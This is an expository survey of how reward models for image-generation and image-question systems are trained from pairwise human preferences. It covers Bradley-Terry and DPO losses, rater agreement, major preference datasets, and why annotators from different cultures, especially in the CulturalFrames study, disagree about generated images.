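# Learning reward models for vision-language systems from pairwise preferences that differ across cultures

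## Preference pairs, reward models and vision-language systems

A reward model is a neural network that learns from human choices between two outputs to score new outputs, giving higher scores to those people tend to prefer. Developers use these scores to evaluate and improve generative AI, including vision-language systems, which handle images and text together. The method works best when people make similar choices, but people from different cultures sometimes choose differently. With images, one missing object can be enough to cause the difference.

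Suppose a text-to-image model, which generates images from written prompts, produces two images for "a bride and groom exchanging vows at their Hindu wedding". Both show a couple in wedding dress. In the first, the couple stands before a sacred fire. The second has no fire but is sharper and better lit. A viewer who knows the rite will probably choose the first, because the fire is central to the ceremony. A viewer who does not know the rite won't notice that anything is missing and may well choose the second because it looks better. This pair is invented, but *CulturalFrames* (Nayak, Bhatia and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 3,637 generated images for ten countries, uses the same prompt to illustrate how models draw what the words state and leave out the fire or the officiating priest, which people from the culture expect without being told.

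### Two kinds of system, two kinds of pair

A preference pair consists of two outputs for the same input and a label marking which one somebody preferred. For a text-to-image model, the input is a prompt and the outputs are images. The label is a single bit, but many factors can influence it. Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* that the two images often differ in style, visual flaws and fidelity to the prompt at the same time, so a reward model can predict most labels from looks alone. If a voter prefers the image of the wedding without a fire, the label does not record whether they judged the fire unimportant or never thought of it.

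The other kind of vision-language system answers questions about images in text. Each preference pair contains two written answers to the same question about an image, such as "What can you cook with these items?" about a photograph of groceries. *Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) contains 5,211 such pairs. In most of them, one answer is right and the other is wrong. Only 654, about one in eight, compare two equally correct answers and record which one people preferred. Cultural disagreement can affect both kinds of pair, but it is easier to overlook in the right-or-wrong pairs because their labels look like facts.

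### From choices to scores

Nearly all reward models rest on a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every output *y* for an input *x* has a score *r(x, y)*, and that the chance of preferring one output to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

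The logistic function σ turns any difference into a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the network so that the choices people actually made become as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising, over all pairs of a preferred output *y_w* and a rejected output *y_l*, the loss

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

If the model scores the wedding image with the fire at 1.2 and the one without it at 0.5, the difference is 0.7, and the model predicts that the annotator will choose the first image with a probability of about 0.67. The loss is about 0.40 if the annotator chose that image and about 1.10 if they chose the other. In the second case, training would narrow the gap between the scores and eventually reverse their order.

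Under this loss, adding the same number to every score for a given prompt changes no probability, so the data determine scores only up to a constant that can differ between prompts. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proves this for a wider family of ranking models. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) draws the practical conclusion that a score of 0.8 has no stable meaning across prompts. A lower average score for images of Indian weddings than for images of Polish ones would therefore not by itself show that people find the Indian images worse.

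The loss also never reaches zero. It keeps falling as the gap between the two scores widens, even when the network already orders the pair correctly. *Think Before You Score* (Bai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports that when a model that scores images one at a time was trained with a reward of Bradley-Terry form, its scores drifted towards the two ends of the scale. A wide gap is then poor evidence of a strong preference. The formula has no term for the person who chose, so each output gets the same score regardless of who is judging it.

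### Inside a visual reward model

A current visual reward model has three main parts. An image encoder converts the picture into a sequence of vectors, a language model processes those vectors together with the text, and a scalar head reduces the result to a number. The head is often just one linear layer on the language model's final hidden state, as described in *Debiasing Text-to-Image Evaluation via Implicit Cultural Alignment Reward Modeling* (Chang and Chen, 2026). Li and colleagues trained a head with only 2,048 parameters on top of a frozen vision-language model of two billion parameters. Changing which layer the head reads from improved accuracy more than adjusting the training did. On the four-billion-parameter version, an intermediate layer gave 5.8 points more accuracy than the last one.

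Earlier designs were simpler. In *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) trained PickScore, which encodes the prompt and the image separately with CLIP, a model that maps text and pictures into a common space. The score is the inner product of the two vectors.

An automated judge is a general vision-language model that receives instructions, the prompt and one or both outputs, and writes a score or verdict. It needs no preference training and can give reasons, but it is slower than a scalar reward model because it generates text word by word. Chang and Chen report 0.21 seconds per image for their scalar model, about ten times faster than evaluators that work by answering questions. The judge's verdict can also change when the two outputs are swapped. *Becoming Experienced Judges* (2025) therefore reports, alongside ordinary accuracy, a stricter measure that counts a pair as correct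 only if the judge picks the right answer in both orders.

Adding a scalar head and fine-tuning on preferences can make a model worse at matching images to captions. Su and colleagues compared HPSv3, a scalar reward model, with the general model its developers started from. Preference training raised accuracy in predicting human choices between images from 56.6% to 66.8%, but lowered accuracy on Winoground, a test of matching pictures to captions that contain the same things in different arrangements, from 83.4% to 66.9%. Their tests cover objects, positions and counts, not cultural items, but a missing fire is a similar kind of detail.

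### What the score is for

The simplest use of a reward model is evaluation. *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) scored the output of six text-to-image models and ranked the models in the same order as people did.

A reward model can also filter a generator's outputs. In best-of-*n* selection, the generator makes *n* candidates and the user sees only the one with the highest score. Kirstain and colleagues found that people preferred the image PickScore selected to the unfiltered model's image 71.4% of the time. Filtering can also produce training data. *Unified Reward Model for Multimodal Understanding and Generation* (Wang, Zang and colleagues, 2025) presents UnifiedReward, which first ranks a system's outputs in pairs, then scores the winners and losers separately, and keeps the best winner and the worst loser as a new preference pair. No person sees that pair, so any bias in the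 reward model passes into the label.

The third use is tuning by reinforcement learning. The generator produces outputs, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the generator towards higher scores while a penalty holds it near its starting point:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here π is the model under training, π_ref is the model before tuning, KL measures how much their output distributions differ, and β sets how heavily that difference is penalized. Without the penalty, the generator could produce outputs unlike anything the reward model saw in training, for which its scores mean little. The gains from tuning are moderate. With their own reward model, Bai and colleagues raised the image generator FLUX.1-dev from 0.66 to 0.73 on GenEval, which checks whether the objects, counts and positions in a prompt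 appear in the picture. A faulty reward distorts rankings in evaluation, and in tuning it can alter every image the generator makes afterwards.

### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the objective above, whose best solution has a known form: the reference model's probability for each output, multiplied by exp(*r*/β) and rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving that formula for *r* expresses the reward through the tuned model itself, as β times the logarithm of π(*y*|*x*)/π_ref(*y*|*x*), plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses only differences, so the prompt term cancels, and what remains is a loss on the preference pairs alone:

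$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)$$

Before training, the tuned and reference models are identical, so the loss is 0.69. With β at 0.1, doubling the probability of the preferred output and halving that of the rejected one lowers the loss to 0.63. Each update makes the preferred output more likely and the rejected one less likely, with most weight on pairs the model still ranks wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO only on text, in sentiment control, summarisation and dialogue. The formula applies unchanged to answers about images. Diffusion models produce an image by removing noise step by step, and the probability of the finished image is hard to compute. Wang and colleagues therefore use a variant that compares how accurately the tuned and reference models predict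 the noise added to each image in the pair. DPO saves a training stage but keeps the Bradley-Terry assumption that each output has a single score.

### Agreement, rank correlation and accuracy

Inter-rater agreement measures how far annotators give the same labels beyond what chance would produce. The usual statistic is Krippendorff's alpha,

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where *D_o* is the disagreement observed and *D_e* the disagreement expected if labels fell at random. Perfect agreement gives 1, chance gives 0, and systematic opposition gives a negative value. In *CulturalFrames* three annotators rated each image, and alpha came to 0.32 for fit with the prompt, 0.28 for image quality and 0.36 for the overall score, which Nayak and colleagues describe as comparable to or better than earlier studies of cultural understanding.

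Some papers report raw percentage agreement, which looks higher than chance-corrected agreement. Xu and colleagues report that annotators choosing between two images agreed 65.3% of the time. Two people choosing at random would agree half the time, so the chance-corrected figure is only about 0.31.

Rank correlation compares two orderings of the same items. Spearman's coefficient runs from −1 for reversed orders to 1 for identical ones. Without ties, it equals 1 − 6Σ*d*²/(*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *d* is the difference between an item's two ranks and *n* is the number of items. For the six text-to-image models above, the models that raters placed first to sixth rank 2, 4, 3, 1, 5 and 6 by CLIP similarity. The squared differences sum to 14, so the coefficient is 0.60. Kendall's coefficient is the share of item pairs that both orderings rank the same way minus the share they rank oppositely. Here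 11 of the 15 pairs match and 4 do not, which gives 0.47.

Pairwise accuracy is the share of preference pairs in which a model scores the human-preferred output higher, so random guessing gives 50%. The result also depends on how ties are counted. In *VIEScore2* (2026), GPT-5.6-terra scored images one by one on 1,000 text-to-image pairs from Multimodal RewardBench 2 (MMRB2), a set of expert judgements. It gave both images the same score in 285 pairs and returned unusable output for 59. Counting each of those 344 pairs as half correct gives an accuracy of 61.4%, while excluding them gives about 67%. Bai and colleagues exclude ties for models that score one image at a time, so figures from different papers are seldom directly comparable.

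Reported accuracy also depends on a less visible choice, which pairs to include in the test. Yasunaga and colleagues drop comparisons on which three annotators gave three different verdicts or the majority called a draw. Chang and Chen remove about 9% of their pairs because the human scores are too close together. Both steps are sensible ways to reduce noise, but they mean that accuracy is measured on pairs where people largely agreed. Cultural conflict is likely to be found in the removed pairs.

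### Three early datasets and their annotators

Three preference datasets from 2023 shaped the field. Xu and colleagues took prompts written by real users and hired annotators through a professional data company. Most of the annotators had at least a college-level education. After training with a written guide, they ranked between four and nine images per prompt, which yielded 136,892 pairs from 8,878 prompts. Quality inspectors checked each annotation and sent invalid ones back. For the test set, the researchers selected prompts labeled by the annotators who agreed with them most, so the 65.1% accuracy of their reward model, ImageReward, on that set partly measures agreement with a small group of researchers.

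Kirstain and colleagues collected preferences from volunteers through a web application that they advertised on Twitter, Facebook, Discord and Reddit. Users chose among images made from their own prompts and could declare a tie. The version of the dataset used in their experiments has 583,747 training examples from 4,375 users. PickScore predicted these choices with 70.5% accuracy, against 68.0% for human experts, who were friends and colleagues of the researchers, and 56.8% for random guessing under a scoring rule that gives half a point for some ties. Kirstain and colleagues attribute the weak human result to the experts not knowing what the user had in mind. A viewer who does not know the wedding rite is in a similar position. The dataset keeps an anonymous identifier for each user, which does not by itself reveal the user's culture. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) used these identifiers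 to fit separate rewards for the 631 people with the most pairs.

Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) present the largest of the three datasets in *Human Preference Score v2*, with 798,090 choices over some 434,000 images, and use it to train the scoring model HPS v2. They also give the most detail about their annotators. Of the 57 contractors, 32 were women and 25 were men, 37 were aged 25 to 35, and 50 had a college or university education. Their table covers gender, education, age and employment, but not country or culture. Ten people ranked each group of test images, and their agreement ranged from 62% to 93% depending on which two generators had made the images. Agreement was lowest when the images were similar in quality. In the training set, only one person ranked each group, so any disagreement between annotators cannot be recovered from the data.

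### Current general reward models

Newer models build on much stronger vision-language backbones, and many write out an assessment before scoring. Bai and colleagues' Thinking Reward Model writes a checklist for each image, judges each item, then gives a score. On the text-to-image part of MMRB2, they report 59.8% for UnifiedReward, 60.2% for HPSv3, 64.2% for RationalRewards, which also reasons in writing, and 67.9% for their own model. Gemini 3 Pro, a general model acting as judge, reaches 74.4%. The ranking depends on the test, and on GenAI-Bench HPSv3 trails the Thinking Reward Model by only 0.4 points.

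*DT2IT-MRM* (2026) names three main benchmarks for answers about images: VL-RewardBench, with 1,247 samples; Multimodal RewardBench; and MM-RLHF-RewardBench, with 170 samples. On VL-RewardBench, *InternLM-XComposer2.5-Reward* (2025), a scalar model, reported 65.8%, and *Learning What Matters* (2026) lists Skywork-VL-Reward at 73.0%. *BaseReward* (2025) also trains a scalar reward, using the loss given above. UnifiedReward covers images, answers and video. *Omni-Reward* (2025) aims for a single reward model for many modalities, with preferences that people state in free-form text.

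How well these percentages measure usefulness is in dispute. For judges that write their verdicts, Li and colleagues cite a correlation above 0.9 between accuracy on VL-RewardBench and success in best-of-*n* selection, but they found no such link for their own scalar heads. Two heads with similar benchmark accuracy differed by 6.4 points in detecting invented content, and the head that most reduced invented content in captions scored lower on the benchmarks than the one it replaced.

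Older preference data are still in use. UnifiedReward's training set includes 25,600 pairs from the Human Preference Dataset, the series to which Wu and colleagues' collection belongs, and Su and colleagues used ImageReward's pairs in their 2026 experiments. Reward scores therefore still partly reflect the choices of a few dozen contractors and a data company's staff.

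## Cultural groups and how their judgements of images are collected

Recruiting annotators from more countries would broaden the pool, but their choices would still be ambiguous, because a person can prefer an image for being correct, attractive or fitting. The information in a choice also depends on whether the image shows the annotator's own culture or someone else's.

### Accuracy, taste and propriety

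A person may reject an image of a wedding in her own country as inaccurate because people there do not perform the rite that way. She may also reject it as a matter of taste, if she accepts the scene as accurate but finds the picture ugly. Or she may object on grounds of propriety, if the scene is accurate and well drawn but shows something people there would keep private or makes them look backward.

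Complaints that images are inappropriate can look like complaints that they are inaccurate. *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI* (Qadri, Díaz and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which people in India, Pakistan and Sri Lanka discussed AI-generated images of their own countries. One Pakistani participant objected that everyone in the images had a beard. Together the images repeated a Western stereotype, although an image of one bearded Pakistani man is not inaccurate.

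Researchers can ask raters about an image's cultural fit, realism and offensiveness separately. In *An image speaks a thousand words, but can everyone listen?*, Khanuja, Ramamoorthy and colleagues (2024) tested systems that adapt a picture for another country, for instance by swapping one country's food for another's. Raters in seven countries scored whether each result seemed to come from their country, whether it showed a naturally occurring scene, and whether it would offend them or others from their culture. A rater could therefore call an image both typical of Japan and offensive, whereas a pairwise preference combines all these judgements into one label.

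Even when raters score image quality and accuracy separately, their judgements of accuracy can affect the quality score. When raters for *CulturalFrames* gave an image a low quality score, they marked it as "unnatural" about half the time. Nayak and colleagues read through these cases and found that the usual reason was a scene or cultural element that seemed implausible for the setting.

### Own-culture and cross-group judgements

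*CulturalFrames* consists of own-culture judgements, in which members of a group judge images of that group's culture. For the prompt "Polish family passing pierogi platter during afternoon meal", a Polish rater gave one image the lowest score because the food was not pierogi, and no German or Iranian rater saw the image.

*Back to the Communities* (Kiden, Peter and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a cross-group judgement, in which members of different groups judge the same item. Participants in an online workshop asked the image generator Gemini to draw children engaging with technology, then African children, then children in a Congolese village. A South African participant thought the last image reflected everyday conditions in rural Africa. A British participant noticed how "regimented" the African children looked compared with the children in the first image, who seemed to be in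 a museum, and thought the contrast itself conveyed a message. Both participants saw the same pictures, so the difference in their responses came from the viewers. However, two people can't represent two populations, and neither was speaking as a Congolese villager.

Only cross-group data, in which different groups judge the same pair of images for the same prompt, can show that groups conflict. Let *P_g*(*y₁* ≻ *y₂* | *x*) be the probability that a member of group *g* prefers image *y₁* to image *y₂* for prompt *x*. Groups *g* and *h* conflict over a pair when this probability is above one half for *g* and below one half for *h*. If Polish raters see only Polish prompts and Iranian raters see only Iranian ones, no pair has the labels needed to estimate both probabilities. A single scoring function could then fit every label, even if the two groups would disagree about every pair if both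 judged it.

Average ratings do not get round the problem. The mean rating that group *g* gives can be split into the quality of the images it saw and the leniency of its raters:

$$\bar{s}_g = q_g + b_g$$

Nayak and colleagues found that raters in Asian countries tended to give lower scores on several criteria. The generators may draw Asian scenes worse, or the raters may be stricter. Ratings can't separate these two explanations if people only judge images of their own culture. If each rating is modelled as image quality *q_g* plus rater leniency *b_g* for group *g*, adding 0.1 to *q_g* and subtracting 0.1 from *b_g* leaves the predicted ratings unchanged.

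Different answers about the same image also may not reflect disagreement if the question changes with the rater. Khanuja and colleagues ask whether an image seems to come from "your country". A Japanese rater can answer yes and a Nigerian rater no about the same bowl of noodles, even though both think it looks Japanese.

Cross-group data also have a weakness, because when groups disagree about an image's accuracy, one of them may not know the practice shown, like the viewer who does not notice that the sacred fire is missing. Participants in workshops run by Qadri and colleagues expected outsiders to mistake stereotypes for accurate portrayals, and one admitted that he would judge images of Africa by his own preconceptions. Outsiders know their own reactions on questions of taste and propriety, so disagreement there is better evidence of real conflict.

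### Country as a stand-in for culture

Comparing judgements across cultures requires researchers to decide who belongs to each group, and they nearly always group people by country. Nayak and colleagues justify this on the premise that people in one country share a good deal of knowledge, unspoken understanding and norms. Grouping by country also makes recruitment easier, because crowdsourcing platforms can filter people by nationality, birthplace and residence.

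Khanuja and colleagues use countries as a proxy for cultures, though they ask whether borders separate cultures and concede that cultures are hybrid and always changing. They call the national level a practical starting point. Film and television companies already adapt their products by country, since history, policy and regulation shape what people there watch, and researchers can sort web images by the country code in their addresses. Bayramli, Suleymanzade and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Models Through a Global Lens*, use "culture" and "country" interchangeably. Their benchmark, CultDiff, represents each of ten countries with three raters.

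The workshops run by Qadri and colleagues show that grouping people by nationality can hide cultural differences. In Pakistan, three participants who would all pass a nationality filter differed in what they knew about the festival of Nauroz. One, from Skardu, described ten days of celebration with egg-knocking contests. Another knew it as a gathering with music and sport, and the third had never heard of it in Lahore or Karachi. In India, a participant from Kashmir said that image generators add women in hijabs for the sake of diversity, although Muslims are the majority where she lives. Diversity there would mean showing Muslim women without hijabs and women of other faiths.

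A participant from Myanmar told Kiden and colleagues that he had tried almost every AI platform and could not get an image that looked Rohingya. A general sample of Myanmar's citizens would probably not rate this as a failure. National samples also miss diasporas, a limitation that Nayak and colleagues acknowledge.

The ratings in *CulturalFrames* also vary within countries. In Chile, women gave images an average of 0.80 for fit with the prompt and men gave 0.68, while in China women averaged 0.60 and men 0.70. Across all countries, raters aged 45 and over averaged 0.68, compared with 0.75 for those aged 18 to 24. Random splits of raters across the whole dataset differed by only about 0.01, but chance differences would be larger within a single country. Chile's raters over 45 averaged 0.45, but that figure may come from very few people, since Chile had 35 raters with an average age of 31.

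A model can match a country's average preference while being wrong about the subgroups within it. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of work on text models, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) give a hypothetical example in which two subgroups of equal size choose option A 80% and 20% of the time. A model that predicts 20% for the first and 80% for the second is wrong about both, yet it matches the national figure of 50%. Analysing smaller groups would reveal the error, but Wu and Bodhwani also warn that each further division leaves fewer respondents per group. Three raters per country are too few to divide into subgroups.

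### The design of CulturalFrames

Nayak and colleagues compare six datasets on culture in image generation and list *CulturalFrames* as the only one that covers implicit expectations or asks raters to explain their scores. Its ten countries are Brazil, Canada, Chile, China, Germany, India, Iran, Japan, Poland and South Africa, chosen to span the cultural zones of the World Values Survey.

The prompts come from Cultural Atlas, an educational resource that draws on community interviews to explain migrants' cultures to the Australian public. Nayak and colleagues took its paragraphs on important dates, etiquette, religion, family and greetings, and had GPT-4o turn each one into two prompts of under 15 words that a picture could depict. For example, according to one entry, Indians greet the eldest person first and may touch an elder's feet. GPT-4o turned this into "Grandchildren touching grandfather's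 feet at an Indian temple". Two language models then discarded prompts that were abstract or did not fit the culture. Three people from the country then voted on whether each remaining scene occurs in their culture and fits its values, and the researchers kept the prompts that won a majority. This left 983 prompts, about 100 per country.

The procedure favours convention, because a minority practice will rarely win a vote among three people about their country's values. For example, the Atlas entry on religion in Iran notes that many younger citizens have withdrawn from Islam, but the two prompts that Nayak and colleagues show for this entry are a family praying at home and an elderly man praying in a mosque.

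Two open models, Flux 1.0-dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, and two closed models, Imagen3 and GPT-Image, each generated one image per prompt. Imagen3 refused 290 prompts, mainly under rules against depicting children, and GPT-Image refused five, which left 3,637 images. The four models date from 2024 and 2025, so the failure rates below describe an older generation of models.

Three people from the relevant country rated each image, for 10,911 ratings in all. The raters came from the crowdsourcing platform Prolific, and their number ranged from 25 in Japan to 83 in South Africa. They had to be born in the country, hold its nationality, have spent most of their first 18 years there and still live there. Nayak and colleagues dropped the residence rule for China to find enough people. These rules ensure that raters are familiar with the country, but they exclude immigrants and, except for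 China, people who have moved abroad.

Each rater first scored how well the image matched the prompt, with 0 for no match, 0.5 for partial and 1 for complete. For scores below 1, raters had to identify whether the problem involved something stated in the prompt, something left unstated, or both, then highlight the relevant words and explain. They then flagged any stereotypes, judged image quality and gave an overall score from 1 to 5.

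Agreement between raters was modest, with the alphas given earlier of 0.32 for fit, 0.28 for quality and 0.36 overall. Within single countries, alpha for fit ranged from 0.24 to 0.42. For the overall score, Nayak and colleagues also report Fleiss' kappa, which treats a 3 and a 4 as complete disagreement, and it was only 0.06 to 0.14. Some of the disagreement comes from how people use the scale. Two Chinese raters objected that the porridge in an image was not the kind eaten at the Laba Festival, but one scored the image 0 and the other 0.5. In other cases, raters noticed different faults. For an image of a Good Friday meal in Brazil, one rater complained that the fish looked raw and the other that the family did not look Brazilian.

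### What raters found missing

An explicit expectation is something the prompt states, and an implicit expectation is something it leaves out but people from the culture expect to see. In one German example, the prompt was "Casual hug between German friends at a cafe", and a rater could not see the hug, which was an explicit expectation. The rater also said that beer is not typical for a café, which reflects an implicit expectation because the prompt did not mention drinks.

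Raters gave less than full marks for fit in 44% of ratings. Nayak and colleagues break these down by type of complaint, and multiplying by 0.44 gives the share of all ratings:

| Complaint | Share of imperfect ratings | Share of all ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit only | 50.3% | about 22% |
| Implicit only | 31.2% | about 14% |
| Both | 17.9% | about 8% |

Explicit faults appear in 68% of the imperfect ratings and implicit faults in 49%. These figures are easy to misread in the paper's abstract as overall failure rates. Out of all ratings, about 30% report an explicit fault and 22% an implicit one.

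Among the image generators, GPT-Image had the highest average score for fit (0.85), followed by Imagen3 (0.79), Stable Diffusion (0.66) and Flux (0.63). GPT-Image's faults were split roughly evenly between explicit and implicit, while explicit faults made up the largest share for the other three. Raters flagged between 10% and 16% of each model's images as stereotyped.

The share of complaints about things stated in the prompt also varied by country. It was about two thirds in Canada, Poland, Germany and Brazil, about half in India, China and South Africa, and only about a third in Japan and Iran, where most complaints were about missing rituals, clothing or local setting. Chile leaned the same way as Japan and Iran, but less strongly. Nayak and colleagues conclude that image generators increasingly miss implicit expectations in Asia and the Middle East.

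That is plausible, but these are shares of complaints, and each country had its own prompts and raters. The two types are also hard to separate. Among the words raters highlighted most often were "Iranian", "Brazilian", "Chinese" and "Japanese", often because the picture lacked something specific to the country. Such a fault can count as explicit, because the word is in the prompt, or as implicit, because the prompt doesn't state what would make, for example, a room look Iranian. If raters in Germany and Japan classify such cases differently, their shares of explicit and implicit complaints will differ even where the images fail in the same way.

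### From ratings to preference pairs

*CulturalFrames* contains ratings of single images, but the Bradley-Terry loss requires pairs. The ratings can be converted by averaging each image's three overall scores and, for each pair of images from the same prompt, labelling the one with the higher average as preferred. A prompt with four images gives six pairs and one with three images gives three, so the dataset could supply about 5,000 pairs before ties are removed.

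Converting average scores into pairwise preferences discards the size of the difference. An image that scores 4.7 against 1.3 gets the same label as one that scores 3.3 against 3.0. Close pairs are also unreliable, because the two averages may come from different people, none of whom compared the images. If individual scores have a standard deviation of one point around an image's true average, the difference between two averages of three scores has a standard deviation of about 0.8. The label is then wrong about 11% of the time when the true averages are a full point apart, and about 34% of the time when they are a third of a point apart. Dropping close pairs, as Chang and Chen did, would reduce this noise but also remove contested images.

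A pairwise preference does not record a fault that both images share. Nayak and colleagues used Flux to generate four images of visitors removing their shoes before entering a Hindu temple, and in all four people kept their shoes on. Any pair made from these images would record only that one was better, for example because of its lighting or faces, while the original ratings record that all of them failed. For all 20 prompts that the researchers checked this way, at least three of the four images repeated the fault that raters had already flagged, so this problem is likely to be common when one generator supplies both images.

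Bayramli and colleagues asked raters to score how similar a generated image was to three photographs of the same building, garment or dish. A generated image that averaged 3 or more forms a positive pair with the photographs, and one that averaged below 3 forms a negative pair. They use these pairs to train a network to measure similarity, so the pairs do not record a preference between two outputs. The threshold puts scores of 2.9 and 3.0 on opposite sides, but weighting each pair by its human score keeps some of the lost detail. Oddly, this weighting makes the worst failures count least among the negative pairs, because they have the lowest scores.

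Whether people score images or choose between them may also change what they value. In *CulturalFrames*, the overall score had a rank correlation of 0.68 with fit to the prompt and 0.45 with image quality, so raters seem to have put fidelity to the prompt first. Stereotypes correlated only weakly with the overall score (−0.21). Nayak and colleagues note that image quality often dominates when people choose between two images side by side, as in the *Pick-a-Pic* data of Kirstain and colleagues. One likely reason for the difference is that *CulturalFrames* raters had to list what was missing before they gave an overall score, whereas *Pick-a-Pic* users only picked an image. The two studies also used different prompts, raters and generators, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the format. If the format does matter, a reward model trained on pairs derived from ratings will give cultural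 detail more weight than one trained on direct choices.

Khanuja and colleagues combine the two formats. Each rater sees the source image and three adapted versions together, in random order, and scores every version on each question. The same person therefore judges all three versions, and scores accuracy separately from naturalness and offence. They count an adaptation as successful if it visibly changes the image, stays in the same category and seems more local than the original. The best system succeeded on about 30% of simple images for Japan and 5% for Nigeria.

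### Captions and other answers about images

There is less evidence on written answers. In *Vision-Language Models under Cultural and Inclusive Considerations*, Karamolegkou, Rust and colleagues (2024) studied captions for people with visual impairments, who cannot easily check what a caption leaves out. The 60 people they surveyed rated cultural information 4.1 out of 5 on average for helpfulness and 3.9 for importance. They also tended to prefer short captions, which leave less room for detail.

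Karamolegkou and colleagues asked 165 people to search VizWiz, a collection of photographs taken by blind people, for images related to their own culture. They kept the 324 images that at least two people had selected, with 648 new captions from 60 cultures. More than 96% of the annotators thought the existing captions needed a cultural revision.

In a further test, raters preferred the new human captions to those of all six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, whose captions they judged accurate more than 90% of the time. The instructions told raters to treat a caption as bad if it did not reflect the cultural information in the image, so the instructions account for part of this preference. Recruitment aimed for a representative spread of countries, but the description of the procedure does not mention matching raters to the culture in the photograph. The paper's main text describes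 60 people ranking all the captions, but its appendix describes 54 people choosing between two sets.

Labelling captions of these images as right or wrong nonetheless overlooks the cultural details they leave out. *Evaluating Multimodal Language Models as Visual Assistants for Visually Impaired Users* (2025) tested newer models on the images and found that about a third of the captions from two models, Qwen2-VL and Idefics3, were accurate but generic. They left out the name of a symbol or cultural figure, or text in a non-English script. A rater checking for errors would accept "a statue of a seated figure", though one who knows the deity would prefer a caption that names it.

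What annotators see while they work also matters. In *The Case for Perspective in Multimodal Datasets*, Viridiano, Torrent and colleagues (2022) argue that every description of a picture takes a perspective and that datasets should preserve it. They labelled pictures and captions with semantic frames, which are schematic situations such as buying or travelling, and measured how similar the resulting descriptions were. They found that the frames annotators assigned to a picture depended on whether they could see a caption next to it. They studied descriptions, not preferences, but their work suggests that a prompt displayed beside an image may affect what a rater notices. A follow-up, *Framed Multi30K*, adds 158,915 descriptions originally written in Brazilian Portuguese, so that the dataset does not depend on translations to represent Portuguese speakers.

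### Thick evaluation and the need for labels

Qadri and colleagues argue that ratings alone cannot measure cultural representation. They borrow the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's distinction between thin and thick description. A thin description of a wink is that one eye closed, while a thick description is that someone signalled to a friend. Thin evaluation involves checking the objects in an image, and thick evaluation involves asking what the image means to the people it depicts.

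Their evidence comes from 37 participants, 15 in India and 11 each in Pakistan and Sri Lanka. The participants wrote prompts about their own lives and commented on the resulting images alone. They then discussed them in four-hour workshops. The researchers deliberately left "good representation" undefined. From the discussions they drew five standards that people applied:

- Incorrectness: the image gets a specific object wrong, such as Sri Lanka's Lotus Tower.
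- Missingness: expected things never appear, such as beaches in images of Sri Lanka.
- Specificity: a sari is of a northern type and not Marathi.
- Coherence: the parts do not belong together, as when people go boating at a Sikh temple.
- Connotation: the image carries an unwelcome message, such as poverty or backwardness.

Only incorrectness can be checked against facts, as when an image of the Lotus Tower is compared with the real tower. The other standards require knowledge of social life, which participants could not always put into words. Some could say only that an image had "a vibe". Rating forms miss faults that raters cannot name, as well as reactions that do not fit the categories researchers chose beforehand. Discussion also changed participants' opinions, so a score someone gives alone at first sight may differ from the view they would hold after hearing from others in their own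 country.

Kiden and colleagues, whose project involved 59 people from 19 countries, met similar resistance when they planned to turn a long list of cultural elements into a benchmark. Workshop participants, especially those with expertise in cultural studies, warned them against a "universal test". Participants also feared that developers could rig an assessment by relying on whatever is easy to count. The method they settled on keeps some scores but adds discussion. Evaluators describe their own background, write down what an image should and should not contain before they see it, judge at least three images per model and then compare notes with others from the same culture. Writing expectations down first helps capture implicit ones, because the image cannot influence the list.

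Workshop transcripts cannot train a reward model directly, because its loss function requires labels showing which of two outputs won. *CulturalFrames* gathered more than 10,000 ratings, more than any series of four-hour workshops could collect. Qadri and colleagues acknowledge that thick evaluation is hard to scale and that thin measures suit landmarks and other checkable objects. They leave open how the results of thick evaluation should feed into model development. The two approaches can also be combined by using workshops to choose the questions and larger groups of raters to answer them.

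That compromise does not address one objection. In the Pakistan workshop, a participant defended images of women in traditional dress, since most women in a bazaar do dress that way. Another answered that all four images showed the same thing and that one of them could have shown a woman from a modern society. He objected to the set rather than to any single picture, and a label that compares one image with another cannot record that. Nayak and colleagues note a related limit in their own data, where raters saw one image per model and prompt and so could not tell whether a stereotype was a pattern. A reward model trained on pairwise labels could learn that the traditional image is the better of two and then favour it every time. To record the second participant's preference, raters would have to choose between whole sets of images.

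## Disagreement within and between cultural groups

Two people may choose different images from the same pair because one made a mistake, they understood the question differently, they have different tastes, or they come from places where people see such images differently. These four cases look the same in a dataset that records only the choices.

### Four sources of disagreement

A slip is a label that does not match the rater's own judgement, for example because they pressed the wrong button or misread the prompt. *Culture in Action* (2025), which tests generated images of social activities with raters in 11 countries, checks for slips in three ways. Raters must select a specified number on some items, answer some questions twice, and describe in writing what is wrong with an image. A score that contradicts the written description is probably a slip.

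Unclear instructions can cause disagreement by leading raters to answer different questions. *CuRe* (2025), a study of how well image generators depict less common cultural artefacts, examined cases where raters disagreed strongly about how representative an image was. Often a rater's score did not match their own opinion of the image. In other cases, some raters gave more weight to what the image showed and others to specific visual details. Better instructions could reduce both problems.

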